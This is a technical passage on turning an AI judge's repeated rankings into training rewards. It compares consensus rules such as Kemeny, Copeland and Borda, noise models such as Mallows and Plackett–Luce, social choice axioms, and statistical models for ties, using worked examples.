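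*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026) found no clear benefit from using the full Plackett–Luce likelihood instead of splitting an AI judge's rankings into pairs. The judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, ranked images of a simulated robot arm by how far it had progressed with a task. The rankings trained a reward model, which then trained the robot's controller. Both methods used the same number of judge calls. The experiment covered three tasks and rankings of three, four and five images, with five training runs for each setting.

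The split-pair version had the higher average success rate in six of the nine settings and averaged 54% across all nine, compared with 52% for Plackett–Luce. The largest difference favored Plackett–Luce, which succeeded 26% of the time on a button-pressing task with five images, compared with 7% for split pairs. That difference was just significant on its own (p = 0.045), but not after a correction for the number of comparisons (p = 0.405). Success rates varied so much between runs that the experiment could easily have missed a moderate advantage for either method. The experiment also trained one reward model on images from many groups, whereas a team using GRPO may fit separate scores to each group of responses, with far fewer rankings for each fit.

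## Finding a consensus order

Latent-score models explain the judge's rankings with one number per response. Another approach assumes only that the responses have a correct order and that each ranking is an imperfect copy of it. We look for that order and then convert it into rewards, usually with equal gaps between adjacent positions.

### Counting wins or counting disagreements

A response that beats every other head to head, as A does in Example 1, is called a Condorcet winner, and we can put it first. The Copeland rule orders the whole group by how many rivals each response beats. In Example 1, A beats two rivals, B beats one and C beats none, so the order is ABC. In Example 2, every response beats one rival, so all three tie and GRPO gets no training signal from the prompt.

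Copeland treats a 6–4 win and a 10–0 win alike. The Kemeny rule, which the mathematician John Kemeny proposed in 1959, uses every comparison. For a candidate order $R$, it counts the comparisons that contradict the order:

$$D(R) = \sum_{i \text{ above } j \text{ in } R} n_{ji}$$

The Kemeny order is the one with the smallest $D$.

| Order | Disagreements in Example 1 | Disagreements in Example 2 |
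|---|---|---|
| ABC | 8 | 12 |
| BAC | 10 | 16 |
| BCA | 12 | 14 |
| ACB | 18 | 16 |
| CAB | 20 | 14 |
| CBA | 22 | 18 |

The consensus order is ABC in both examples. In Example 1, ABC has 8 disagreements, while BAC, the order by win rate, has 10. In Example 2, ABC places A above C even though six of the ten rankings had C higher.

With three responses in a cycle, the Kemeny rule always reverses the narrowest majority. Young (1994), in *Optimal Group Decisions*, illustrates this with sixty voters who rank three policies by how well they would reduce crime. The voters prefer more police to longer sentences by 33 to 27, longer sentences to job training for ex-convicts by 42 to 18, and job training to more police by 35 to 25. The 33–27 majority is the narrowest, so the Kemeny order is longer sentences, job training, more police. Borda also puts longer sentences first but places more police second,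 so two rules can agree on the best option and still lead to different rewards for the others.

The result in Example 1 is fragile. If the judge had returned five ABC and five BCA rankings, ABC, BAC and BCA would tie with 10 disagreements each. When we resample the rankings as before, A stays alone at the top of the Kemeny order in 63% of samples. B stayed ahead on win rate about as often, so neither result is more stable.

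### Breaking cycles by removing comparisons

We can also see the Kemeny rule as a way of repairing cycles. If we draw an arrow from the winner to the loser of each majority contest, a set of arrows whose removal leaves no cycle is called a *feedback arc set*. Ranking $j$ above $i$ when the majority prefers $i$ by $n_{ij}$ to $n_{ji}$ adds $n_{ij} - n_{ji}$ disagreements, so the Kemeny rule removes the feedback arc set with the smallest total margin.

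A simpler version ignores the margins and removes as few arrows as possible. In Example 2, removing any one of the three arrows breaks the cycle, so ABC, BCA and CAB tie. Counting the margins gives ABC, because C beats A by 2 and the other two wins are by 4.

*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) adds the restriction that an arrow representing a unanimous verdict can't be removed. With full rankings, this restriction can always be met because unanimous verdicts can't form a cycle among themselves, so every cycle contains at least one contested arrow that can be removed.

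### Why the computation is harmless here

Finding a Kemeny order is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large table. But eight responses have only 40,320 possible orders, and checking 28 pairs in each takes about 1.1 million additions. A computer can do that in a fraction of a second, far less time than one call to the judge.

Sixteen responses have about 21 trillion orders, but we don't need to list them. Let $D(S)$ be the fewest disagreements possible within a subset $S$. Whichever response $i$ comes last in $S$, the others must be in their own best order, so

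$$D(S) = \min_{i \in S} \Big( D(S \setminus \{i\}) + \sum_{j \in S \setminus \{i\}} n_{ij} \Big).$$

Working up from small subsets to the full group takes about half a million such steps for 16 responses. For much larger sets, Young gives an integer programme. Its variable $x_{ij}$ equals 1 if $i$ goes above $j$ and 0 otherwise, and the constraint $x_{ij} + x_{jk} + x_{ki} \le 2$ rules out cycles.

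A shortcut is to sort by losses, which Nasipuri and colleagues note gives an order with at most five times the minimum number of disagreements. If we count lost comparisons, this is the Borda order, so sorting by win rate roughly approximates the Kemeny order. In Example 1, the Borda order has 10 disagreements, and the minimum is 8.

### The noise model behind Kemeny

The statistician Colin Mallows described a noise model in 1957 that leads directly to the Kemeny rule. Let $d(r, c)$ be the number of pairs that a ranking $r$ puts in the opposite order from the correct order $c$. The Mallows model gives each ranking the probability

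$$P(r \mid c) = \frac{q^{\,d(r,c)}}{Z(q)}, \qquad Z(q) = \prod_{k=1}^{K}\left(1 + q + \dots + q^{k-1}\right).$$

The parameter $q$ runs from 0 to 1, and each additional reversed pair multiplies a ranking's probability by $q$. At $q = 0$ the judge always returns the correct order, and at $q = 1$ all rankings are equally likely. Two neighbours in the correct order keep their relative order with probability $1/(1+q)$.

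For $N$ independent rankings, we multiply the probabilities:

$$P(r_1, \dots, r_N \mid c) = \frac{q^{\,d(r_1,c) + \dots + d(r_N,c)}}{Z(q)^N} = \frac{q^{D(c)}}{Z(q)^N}$$

The denominator is the same for every $c$, because relabelling the responses doesn't change how many rankings lie at each distance. Since $q$ is below 1, the probability is highest when $D(c)$ is smallest. The most likely correct order is therefore the Kemeny order, whatever the noise level.

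In 1785, Condorcet similarly assumed that a voter compares each pair correctly with a fixed probability $p > 1/2$, independently of the other pairs. If we discard any set of answers that contains a cycle, this becomes the Mallows model with $q = (1-p)/p$. Condorcet solved the problem of finding the most likely correct order for two and three candidates. Two centuries later, Young found the general solution and showed that it matched Kemeny's rule (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2012, *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*).

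The fixed probability is a strong assumption for a judge. It means the judge is as likely to order two nearly identical responses correctly as a good answer and a poor one, provided each pair is adjacent in the correct order. *Maximum likelihood approach to vote aggregation with variable probabilities* lets $p$ vary from pair to pair and shows that the most likely order may then not put the Condorcet winner first.

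In Example 1, a small variation in the judge's accuracy is enough to change which order is more likely. If the 30 pairwise results are independent and the judge is right about neighbouring responses 60% of the time, BAC becomes more likely than ABC once the judge is right more than about 65% of the time about the first and last responses. BAC gains because it puts B and C at opposite ends, and the judge always ranked those two the same way. BAC is also more likely if we estimate both accuracies from the data.

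### The noise level can change the best response

Training may need the best response more than the best order, and these are different questions. The probability that A is best is the total for every order with A on top. Before seeing the rankings, suppose all six orders are equally likely. In Example 1, the total for A is then proportional to $q^8 + q^{18}$ and the total for B to $q^{10} + q^{12}$. Dividing by $q^8$, A is more likely to be best when

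$$1 + q^{10} > q^2 + q^4.$$

This holds for $q$ below about 0.83. Above that, B is more likely to be best, even though ABC is still the most likely single order.

| $q$ | Neighbours in the right order | A is best | B is best | C is best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 83% | 96% | 4% | 0% |
| 0.43 | 70% | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| 0.60 | 63% | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| 0.83 | 55% | 46% | 47% | 7% |
| 0.90 | 53% | 41% | 44% | 15% |

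B gains because its two orders, with 10 and 12 disagreements, are both fairly good, while A has the best order but also a very poor one, ACB, with 18. Only the best order matters when the judge is reliable, but as the judge gets close to guessing, all the orders matter almost equally and B has the better average.

This is an instance of a general result in Young's *Condorcet's Theory of Voting* (1988). Contrary to what Condorcet believed, the candidate who beats all others is not always the most likely to be best, and Borda's rule sometimes gives a better estimate. When $p$ is close to one half, the Borda winner is the most likely to be best. When $p$ is close to 1, the most likely is the candidate whose worst head-to-head result is better than any other candidate's worst. In Example 1, that candidate is A.

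We can derive the Borda half of the result from the Mallows model. If $q = 1 - \epsilon$ for a tiny $\epsilon$, then $q^D \approx 1 - \epsilon D$, so only the average of $D$ over all orders with response $i$ on top matters. If $b_i$ is the Borda score, that average is

$$N(K-1) - b_i + \frac{N}{2}\binom{K-1}{2}.$$

The first two terms count the comparisons that $i$ lost. The last term is the same for every response, because the other responses appear in all possible orders and each comparison between them is wrong half the time. The response with the highest Borda score therefore has the lowest average. In Example 1 the averages are 13 for A, 11 for B and 21 for C.

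We can estimate $q$ by matching the average distance from ABC, which is 0.8 reversed pairs per ranking. This gives $q \approx 0.43$, which favours A. But ten rankings determine $q$ only loosely. Averaged over the possible orders, the data are only about 2.5 times as likely at 0.43 as at the crossover of 0.83. If we treat every value of $q$ as equally plausible beforehand, the probability that A is best falls from 82% to about 70%, with 27% for B.

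### Two models with different winners

We can compare the Mallows and Plackett–Luce models by the log-likelihood of the ten rankings, where a value closer to zero means a better fit. Fitted to Example 1, Mallows has a log-likelihood of about −15.1 and puts A first, while Plackett–Luce has about −15.4 and puts B first. The data are only about 1.4 times as likely under Mallows, which is far too little to choose between the models.

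Neither model fits well. If all six rankings were equally likely, the log-likelihood would be −17.9, and a model that reproduced the observed shares of 60% and 40% would reach −6.7. Both fitted models have log-likelihoods much closer to that of random guessing. Mallows predicts that 37% of rankings will be BAC or ACB, each one swap away from ABC. The judge returned neither in ten attempts, which would happen about 1% of the time under the model. Plackett–Luce also overpredicts BAC. The poor fit supports the earlier suspicion that the BCA rankings are not just slips from ABC, but neither model allows for another explanation.

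In Example 2, the fitted $q$ is about 0.72 and the log-likelihood is −17.4, half a unit better than random guessing. The Kemeny order ABC looks just as definite as in Example 1, and evenly spaced rewards would give the same advantages in both examples. The order alone doesn't show how weak the evidence is, so a team that uses Kemeny orders should also record the fitted $q$ or the number of disagreements.

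### Which voting rules are estimates of something

Kemeny's rule gives the best estimate under one noise model. Conitzer and Sandholm studied whether every voting rule has such a model, assuming that votes are independent and come from the same noise distribution. They considered the question separately for estimating the winner and for estimating the full order.

Borda and all other rules that give points for positions pass both tests. To prove this for the winner, suppose that when $w$ is the best response, the probability of a ranking is proportional to 2 raised to the number of points $w$ gets from it. The product of these probabilities over all rankings is then proportional to 2 raised to $w$'s total score, so the response with the highest score is the most likely winner.

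In a group of three, the Borda noise model and a Mallows model with $q = 1/2$ both place the best response first, second and last with probabilities in the ratio 4:2:1. But in Example 1, the Borda noise model gives B an 80% probability of being best, while the Mallows model gives A a 76% probability.

The two rules differ because Mallows counts the judge's consistency on B and C as evidence that A is best, and Borda does not. The positions of A and B alone favour B by 4 to 1, since B is never last. The Borda noise model uses only those positions, because it treats the order of the remaining responses as random. Mallows also takes into account how well the rest of the order fits. If A is best, the remaining comparison is B against C, which B wins 10 to 0. If B is best, it is A against C, a 6–4 split that looks much noisier. This difference in noise favours A by about 13 to 1, which outweighs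 B's advantage.

Some rules have no such noise model. Suppose a rule gives the same result on two batches of rankings and a different result when we pool them. It can't be a maximum-likelihood estimate, because if one answer is the most likely given each batch, it is also the most likely given both. Conitzer and Sandholm's example for the single transferable vote, which repeatedly drops the response with the fewest first places, is easy to follow:

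1. In the first batch of 13, six rankings are BAC, four are ABC and three are CAB. C drops out, and A beats B by 7 to 6.
2. The second batch is the same with B and C exchanged, so A wins again.
3. In the pooled 26 rankings, B and C have nine first places each and A has eight. A drops out first.

The single transferable vote therefore can't be an estimate of the winner, although it can be an estimate of the full order. Copeland, maximin and ranked pairs fail both tests. Maximin ranks responses by their worst pairwise result, and ranked pairs accepts majority verdicts from the strongest down, skipping any that would complete a cycle. In one example with five candidates, two batches of rankings have the same Copeland winner, but pooling them produces a different one.

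| Rule | Example 1 | Example 2 | What it can estimate under independent noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda (win rate) | BAC | ABC | Winner or order |
| Kemeny | ABC | ABC | Order |
| Single transferable vote | ABC | Depends on a tie | Order |
| Ranked pairs | ABC | ABC | Neither |
| Maximin | ABC | A first, B and C tie | Neither |
| Copeland | ABC | Three-way tie | Neither |

I would not reject Copeland for this reason alone. Conitzer and Sandholm also prove that every voting rule is a maximum-likelihood estimate for some noise model if the votes may depend on each other. A judge's repeated rankings often do, for instance when they share a prompt order. But a rule that fails the test can be awkward in practice, because two batches of rankings of the same group can each produce the same winner, yet produce a different one when combined.

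### What the axioms require

Social choice theorists often compare rules by *axioms*, conditions that a good rule should meet. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defines four axioms that apply to learned rewards. A fifth, independence of irrelevant alternatives, goes back to Condorcet's criticism of Borda.

| Axiom | Requirement in Example 1 | Win rate | Copeland | Kemeny |
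|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto optimality | B above C, since all ten rankings agree | Met | Met | Met |
| Majority consistency | A first, since most rankings put it first | Broken | Met | Met |
| Condorcet consistency | A first, since it beats each rival | Broken | Met | Met |
| Pairwise majority consistency | ABC, since a majority supports each pair | Broken | Met | Met |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The order of A and B doesn't depend on C | Broken | Met here, but not in general | Met here, but not in general |

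Condorcet's example has 81 voters and three candidates. Peter beats Paul by 41 to 40 and Jack by 60 to 21, but Paul wins the Borda count because he beats Jack by an even larger margin. Condorcet objected that results against Jack are irrelevant to whether Peter is better than Paul.

The objection is stronger in training, because the model samples the group at random. With only A and B in the group, A's win rate is 0.6 and B's is 0.4. If the model also happens to write C, a mediocre response, B overtakes A and training reinforces B more than A. The reply is that A's four losses to C are evidence of a weakness in A, and a rule that fully satisfies this axiom has to ignore them.

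Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that with three or more options, a rule that always returns an order and meets both Pareto optimality and independence must copy one voter and ignore the rest. Kemeny breaks independence in Example 2, where it ranks A above C, but C beats A by 6 to 4 if we remove B. It does meet a weaker version of independence, in which the order within any unbroken stretch of a Kemeny order remains optimal if we remove everything outside that stretch. Deleting the worst responses therefore gives no reason to reorder the others.

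How much the axioms matter for a single judge depends on why its rankings differ between calls. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, argue that maximum likelihood is suitable when people make noisy estimates of a shared truth, while axioms are suitable when people's values differ. Unlike voters, repeated calls to one judge have no right to be heard, so if their differences are random error, following the majority is justified only if it makes the estimate more accurate. If the calls apply different criteria, the comparison with voters is closer.

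### When one reward function must cover every prompt

So far each response in a group could have any score, but a reward model has to compute scores for new responses from their features. Ge and colleagues study the simplest case, where the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. They prove that fitting such a reward with the Bradley–Terry loss, or almost any other convex loss, can violate both pairwise majority consistency and Pareto optimality. Violating Pareto optimality means that the learned reward can put C above B even if every ranking has B above C.

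A small example from Nasipuri and colleagues shows how a restricted reward can go wrong. The only feature is 0 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C. Any linear reward rises or falls steadily with this feature, so it can produce only the orders ABC and CBA. If the judge's consensus is BCA, no weight will match it, and the fit must get some comparisons wrong to get others right.

Switching to majority verdicts doesn't fully solve the problem. Ge and colleagues show that any linear rule that uses only the winner of each majority contest must sometimes violate Pareto optimality. Their alternative fills the ranking from the top. At each position, it tries responses in Copeland order and accepts the first that some linear reward can place there without contradicting a unanimous verdict. This method meets both axioms, provided that each input ranking could have come from a linear reward.

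Nasipuri and colleagues drop that condition. They add a correction to each response's linear reward and find the smallest total correction that satisfies the axioms. The corrections can't be used on new responses, so a second version also penalizes the comparisons that the linear part gets wrong. On a dataset of human deliberation with labels from individual annotators, its linear reward had 16% fewer axiom violations than the Bradley–Terry fit.

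These worst-case results matter when a team trains a reward model on the judge's rankings, as Katkuri and colleagues did for their robot arm. They don't apply when a team scores each group separately. In that case, if every response has its own free score and the numbers of comparisons are equal, Bradley–Terry gives the Borda order, which always respects unanimous verdicts.

Xiao and colleagues argue that training on human preferences works well, even though its rewards can break majority rules, because developers usually pay for only one label per pair. Each pair then has a 1–0 result, and an unrestricted Bradley–Terry fit puts a Condorcet winner first. With several labels per pair, the fit gives the Borda order instead. To avoid this, they replace each pair's labels with a single majority verdict before fitting, and prove that the resulting order is Copeland's.

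The result is limited because the fit follows only the verdicts it receives, and a single verdict may not match the majority of many. Suppose we make one call per pair, and each call favours each response in the proportions of Example 1. B then wins both its comparisons 40% of the time, A wins both 36% of the time, and the remaining 24% of cases are cycles. The fit therefore puts B on top slightly more often than A.

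For a single group, the majority-verdict method also gives a Condorcet winner an infinite Bradley–Terry score unless a prior is used, because the winner beats every other item in the reduced data. That data omits the margins, so the fitted gaps between scores depend on the prior and the number of majority wins. Counting the majority wins gives the same order with less work.

### How often the rules disagree in practice

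The largest comparison of ranking rules on AI data gave more reassuring results than Example 1. In *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling*, Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues (2026) applied 72 ranking methods to 20 reasoning models. Each model answered 120 questions, 30 from each of four mathematics competitions, and answered each question 80 times. The study compared each method's ranking with the models' order by average accuracy.

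On each competition, the other methods averaged a Kendall's $\tau$ of 0.93 to 0.95 with the reference. For 20 models, that means about five to seven of the 190 pairs were in the opposite order. Between 19 and 34 methods reproduced the reference exactly. On the pooled data, Kemeny also matched it, and Copeland and ranked pairs nearly did.

The main outliers were variants of minimax (another name for maximin) and Nanson's rule, which repeatedly drops candidates with below-average Borda scores. One or the other had the lowest agreement on three of the four competitions, and minimax's agreement fell to 0.68 on one of them, which means about 30 pairs were reversed. Minimax may do badly because it scores each model on only one result.

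Nanson's rule also shows that a stable rule can consistently produce an order that differs from the accuracy order. When Hariri and colleagues used one answer per question on the pooled data, one version of the rule came closest of all the methods to its own final order, with a $\tau$ of 0.89. Its agreement with the accuracy order was only 0.81, lower than that of many less stable methods.

More data doesn't always make ranking rules agree. Hariri and colleagues construct an example with three models and eight questions in which one model has the highest accuracy, but a Bradley–Terry fit that ignores ties ranks another model first. Repeating the same eight results any number of times changes neither order.

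Agreement this high is probably more than we should expect from a judge's rankings, because these data are right and wrong answers instead of opinions. Suppose two models answer the same questions. The number that only the first gets right, minus the number that only the second gets right, equals the difference in their total correct answers. Every pairwise margin is therefore an exact difference between two scores, so the pairwise table can't contain a cycle. For that reason alone, methods that work from this table, such as HodgeRank, will often agree with average accuracy. For Kemeny and Copeland, each question instead counted as a voter that ranks the models, so their results can differ from average accuracy. On the four separate competitions, Kemeny never matched the reference exactly.

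## Ties: what they mean and how to count them

Examples 1 and 2 contain no ties, but a judge that is allowed to answer "tie" often will, for different reasons. In one prompt that Liu and colleagues tested in *Voting with the Graph*, the judge is told to answer "tie" when it can't determine which response is better, when both are reasonable but focus on different aspects, or when the difference in quality isn't significant enough. All three cases are recorded as ties, although they call for different treatment.

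### What a tie can report

In the simplest case, a tie means that the two responses are equally good. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) includes pairs with the same substantive answer that differ only in citation-like formatting. The right verdict for these pairs is a tie, which is evidence that both responses deserve the same reward. Counting the tie as half a win for each response pulls their scores together, as it should.

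A judge may also miss a real difference because it is small. On pairs with a moderate gap in quality, the same paper counts ties as lost resolution. Coarse scoring scales are a common cause. In Landesberg's data, when the judge scored responses separately, at least two shared the top score 99% of the time, yet the same judge could separate most tied pairs when it compared them directly. The best remedy is therefore to ask the judge a finer question, such as a direct comparison. If that takes too many calls, an alternative is the Rao–Kupper model below, which treats a tie as a difference under the judge's threshold.

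Sometimes the judge doesn't choose between two responses. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) models this indecision as the result of several priorities that favour different options. Suppose A is accurate but dull and B is lively but careless. The judge might still be undecided after A is made slightly more accurate, whereas if A and B had been exactly equal, that improvement would make A the winner. This kind of tie isn't evidence of equal quality, so it is better to treat the comparison as missing and have the judge compare the responses on each criterion separately.

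Finally, a program may record a tie because the verdict flipped when the responses swapped order. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* analyses sets of four verdicts on a pair, two in each order. At temperature zero, a Qwen judge split two to two in 929 sets, and in 905 of them it had chosen the response shown first on every call. Such a split shows position bias and gives little information about quality.

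One treatment is to add a position term $\beta$ to the score model, so that the response shown first wins with probability $\sigma(s_{\text{first}} - s_{\text{second}} + \beta)$. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin, 2026) uses such a term for a judge that compares cover letters. When $\beta$ is large, the judge's choice is likely to flip when the order is swapped, whatever the score gap, so a flip barely affects the fitted scores.

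A simpler option is to count the winner in each order as one win, which has the same effect as half-wins. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) instead picks a winner at random when the two orders disagree. This is right on average but adds noise. If the two orders disagree on all three pairs among three responses, the random winners form a cycle a quarter of the time.

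| What the tie reports | How to check | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Equal quality | Forced choices split evenly in both orders | Half a win each |
| A difference too small to see | Forced choices or finer questions favour one side | Ask a finer question, or fit Rao–Kupper |
| No decision | Verdicts on separate criteria conflict | Drop the tie and judge each criterion |
| A verdict that flips with the order | The same position wins both times | Fit a position term, or count one win per order |

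### One pair under four rules

Suppose the judge compares A and B ten times, and A wins $w = 5$ times, loses $l = 1$ time and ties $t = 4$ times. We want the score gap $d = s_A - s_B$ on the Bradley–Terry scale, where $d$ is the logarithm of the odds that A wins.

If we drop the ties, the gap is $\log(w/l) = \log 5 = 1.61$. If we count each as half a win, it is

$$d = \log\frac{w + t/2}{l + t/2} = \log\frac{7}{3} = 0.85.$$

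The other two rules give ties their own probability. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) explains the reasoning behind each.

Rao and Kupper argued in 1967 that a judge may be unable to perceive small differences. In their model, the judge perceives the gap $d$ plus logistic noise and names a winner only if the perceived difference exceeds a threshold, $\log \nu$. With strengths $\pi_i = e^{s_i}$, this gives

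$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{\pi_A}{\pi_A + \nu \pi_B}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{(\nu^2 - 1)\,\pi_A \pi_B}{(\pi_A + \nu \pi_B)(\pi_B + \nu \pi_A)}.$$

At $\nu = 1$ there are no ties and the model is Bradley–Terry. At $\nu = 3$, two equal responses tie half the time.

Davidson's model, from 1970, starts from a different requirement, that the odds of A winning rather than losing should always be $\pi_A/\pi_B$. It makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities:

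$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{\pi_A}{\pi_A + \pi_B + 2\delta\sqrt{\pi_A \pi_B}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{2\delta\sqrt{\pi_A \pi_B}}{\pi_A + \pi_B + 2\delta\sqrt{\pi_A \pi_B}}$$

Ties are again most likely between equal responses, which tie half the time when $\delta = 1$. Some papers define $\delta$ differently. Hariri and colleagues, for example, leave out the factor of 2, so their value is twice as large for the same data.

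| Rule | Score gap | Tie parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Drop ties | 1.61 | – |
| Half a win each | 0.85 | – |
| Rao–Kupper | 1.10 | $\nu = 3$ |
| Davidson | 1.61 | $\delta = 0.89$ |

The table uses the tie parameters that best fit these ten verdicts. With them, both models reproduce the data exactly, predicting 50% wins, 40% ties and 10% losses. We therefore couldn't determine whether the gap is 1.10 or 1.61 from any number of further calls on this pair. The answer depends on how we think the judge arrives at a tie.

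Rao–Kupper gives a smaller gap than dropping because a threshold filters the verdicts. Large perceived differences favour the better response more often than small ones do, so the decided comparisons exaggerate A's lead. A wins them 5 to 1, but the fitted odds with no threshold are only 3 to 1. The fitted gap has a simple form:

$$d = \frac{1}{2}\left(\log\frac{w}{l} + \log\frac{w+t}{l+t}\right)$$

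This is halfway between dropping the ties and counting each one as a full win for both sides. Using a threshold taken from elsewhere changes the result to 0.86 for $\nu = 2$ or 1.48 for $\nu = 5$.

Davidson's model gives the same gap as dropping ties because it works in two steps, which Arnaudo and colleagues describe as a gate. The judge first decides whether to declare a tie. If it doesn't declare one, A wins with the ordinary Bradley–Terry probability. For an isolated pair, the tie parameter can fit all four ties, so the gap depends only on the 5 to 1 record. Rao–Kupper can't be split this way because its threshold also changes the odds among decided comparisons.

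With only two responses, GRPO would turn any of these gaps into advantages of +1 and −1. The choice of rule matters in larger groups, and in training methods that don't divide by the standard deviation.

### When several pairs share one tie parameter

A group of eight responses has 28 pairs, and the standard models fit one tie parameter to all of them, so how the judge ranks other pairs affects how its ties between A and B count. Suppose the judge also compares C and D ten times, and they turn out evenly matched.

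| Wins, losses and ties for C against D | Rao–Kupper gap between A and B | Davidson gap between A and B |
|---|---|---|
| No such pair | 1.10 | 1.61 |
| 5, 5 and 0 | 0.74 | 1.08 |
| 1, 1 and 8 | 1.56 | 2.47 |

If the judge never ties C and D, it seems to call ties sparingly, so four ties between A and B suggest that they are close. If it ties C and D eight times out of ten, it seems to call ties readily, and A's five wins count for more.

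On an isolated pair, Davidson's model matches the result of dropping ties. But when the judge compares every pair in a group equally often, the model ranks the responses in the same order as counting each tie as half a win. As with Bradley–Terry, this is because each response's wins plus half its ties must equal the total the model predicts at the best fit, and that total rises with the response's score.

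Counting ties as half-wins and dropping them can produce different orders. Suppose A and B each beat the other five times, A beats C once and ties with it nine times, and B beats C seven times and loses three. If ties count as half-wins, B has a win rate of 0.60 and A has 0.525. If we drop ties and average the shares of decided comparisons, B still has 0.60 but A has 0.75, because its only decided comparison with C was a win.

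Chen and colleagues fix Davidson's parameter at $\delta = 1$, which makes the denominator $(\sqrt{\pi_A} + \sqrt{\pi_B})^2$. The fitted scores are then exactly twice the Bradley–Terry scores with half-wins. In the 5–1–4 example, the gap is 1.69 instead of 0.85. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which removes the factor of two, so both methods give identical advantages.

At the other extreme, we could give every pair its own tie parameter. Each parameter would account for all of that pair's ties, so the scores would be the same as if we had dropped the ties. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) takes a middle course by letting the tendency to tie vary between pairs according to a small number of shared factors. This is practical for a leaderboard with many votes, but ten verdicts per pair in one small group are probably too few to estimate those factors.

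### Tied places and hidden ties in rankings

A judge that ranks a whole group can also tie several responses. Three responses have 13 possible rankings if ties are allowed and 6 if they aren't. Ten responses have 102,247,563 with ties. The simplest way to count a tie is to give each response in the tied pair half a win. If A and B tie above C, then A, B and C get 1.5, 1.5 and 0 Borda points. The Kemeny rule gives the same result whether tied pairs count as half-wins or are dropped, because each tie counted as half-wins adds the same half disagreement to every candidate order.

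Tran, Phung and Venkatesh (2018), in *Probabilistic Models over Ordered Partitions with Application in Learning to Rank*, extend Plackett–Luce to tied places. The judge first chooses the set of responses that share the top place, then the set that shares the next, and so on. If $G_k$ is the set chosen at step $k$ and $R_k$ contains all the responses still available, their simplest version gives

$$P(G_1 \succ G_2 \succ \dots) = \prod_k \frac{1}{C_k} \cdot \frac{\frac{1}{|G_k|}\sum_{i \in G_k} \pi_i}{\sum_{i \in R_k} \pi_i},$$

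where $C_k$ depends only on how many responses are left.

This version uses the average strength of a tied set. Strengths of 0.9 and 0.1 have the same average as 0.5 and 0.5, so a tie doesn't pull two scores together. With only two responses, the probability of a tie is one third whatever their strengths. The model therefore ignores the comparison between tied responses, but it still uses the evidence that both beat those ranked below. The Davidson–Luce model uses the geometric mean, which is 0.5 for two strengths of 0.5 but 0.3 for 0.9 and 0.1, so a tie counts as evidence of similar quality.

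Many prompts require a strict order, and a judge that finds two responses equal then has to put one first anyway. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, worked out what happens if it chooses at random. Fitting Bradley–Terry to the forced choices is then equivalent to counting half-wins, even though the data contain no ties. If the judge really follows Rao–Kupper with a gap $d$, the fitted gap approaches

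$$\hat{d} = d + \log\frac{2\nu + (1+\nu^2)e^{-d}}{1 + \nu^2 + 2\nu e^{-d}}.$$

The second term always has the opposite sign to $d$, so hidden ties shrink the gap by at most $\log\frac{1+\nu^2}{2\nu}$ but don't change the order of the two responses. In our example, $\nu = 3$ and the true gap of 1.10 shrinks to 0.85, the same figure we get by counting each tie as half a win.

Repeated rankings can reveal a hidden tie if the order of the responses in the prompt changes between calls. Two equal responses should then each rank above the other about half the time, while the other responses keep their positions. If the order stayed fixed, a judge that breaks ties by prompt order would return the same ranking every time and appear certain.

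A near-even split in a single pair isn't enough to identify a tie. In Example 1, A and B split 6–4, but they aren't tied above C, because the judge would then return a mixture of ABC and BAC, and it never returns BAC.

You also can't tell from repeated forced choices how often the judge would have called a tie. If a judge would pick A five times in ten, B once and a tie four times, then forcing it to choose gives A seven wins in ten on average, assuming it splits the ties evenly. A judge that never sees a tie and prefers A 70% of the time gives the same result. Telling the two apart requires offering a tie option on at least some calls.

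### Do draws mean equality?

All the models above that use ties as evidence about the gap assume that ties are more common between responses of similar quality. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) questions the equivalent assumption for leaderboards. It uses three datasets from Chatbot Arena, where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer or declare a draw. The datasets contain about 106,000 votes on text models, 24,000 on models that search the web and 30,000 on models that read images. Between 30 and 40% of the votes are draws.

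GPT-4.1 rated 3,000 of the text questions for difficulty and subjectivity on a scale from 0 to 5. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on questions with the lowest difficulty rating, and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. The gap between the two models' own ratings hardly mattered. Draws were slightly less common only among the 10% of votes with the largest gaps, with risk ratios of 0.89 to 0.96.

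The team also tested four rating systems, including Elo (used in chess) and an online version of Bradley–Terry. After a draw, these systems normally move the two ratings closer together. Skipping these updates improved predictions of later votes, including draws, by 3.0% for Elo, 1.1% for Bradley–Terry and less for the other two. These percentages are relative to accuracies that were mostly below 50%, so the absolute gains are small. Leaving out the same number of votes at random gave no improvement, so using less data doesn't explain the gains.

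Tang and colleagues conclude that draws mostly reflect the question rather than equality between the models. This conflicts less with Rao–Kupper and Davidson than it seems to, because a leaderboard rating averages over many questions, whereas a GRPO score describes one response to one prompt. If a strong and a weak model both name the capital of France correctly, a draw is the right verdict on their answers, even though it is poor evidence that the models are equal.

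The tie models also predict that a small gap between scores makes a tie only modestly less likely. With $\delta = 1$, Davidson's model gives a tie a probability of 50% for equal scores and 46% for a gap of 1.10. Rao–Kupper with $\nu = 3$ gives 50% and 40%. Noise from differences between questions could easily hide changes of that size.

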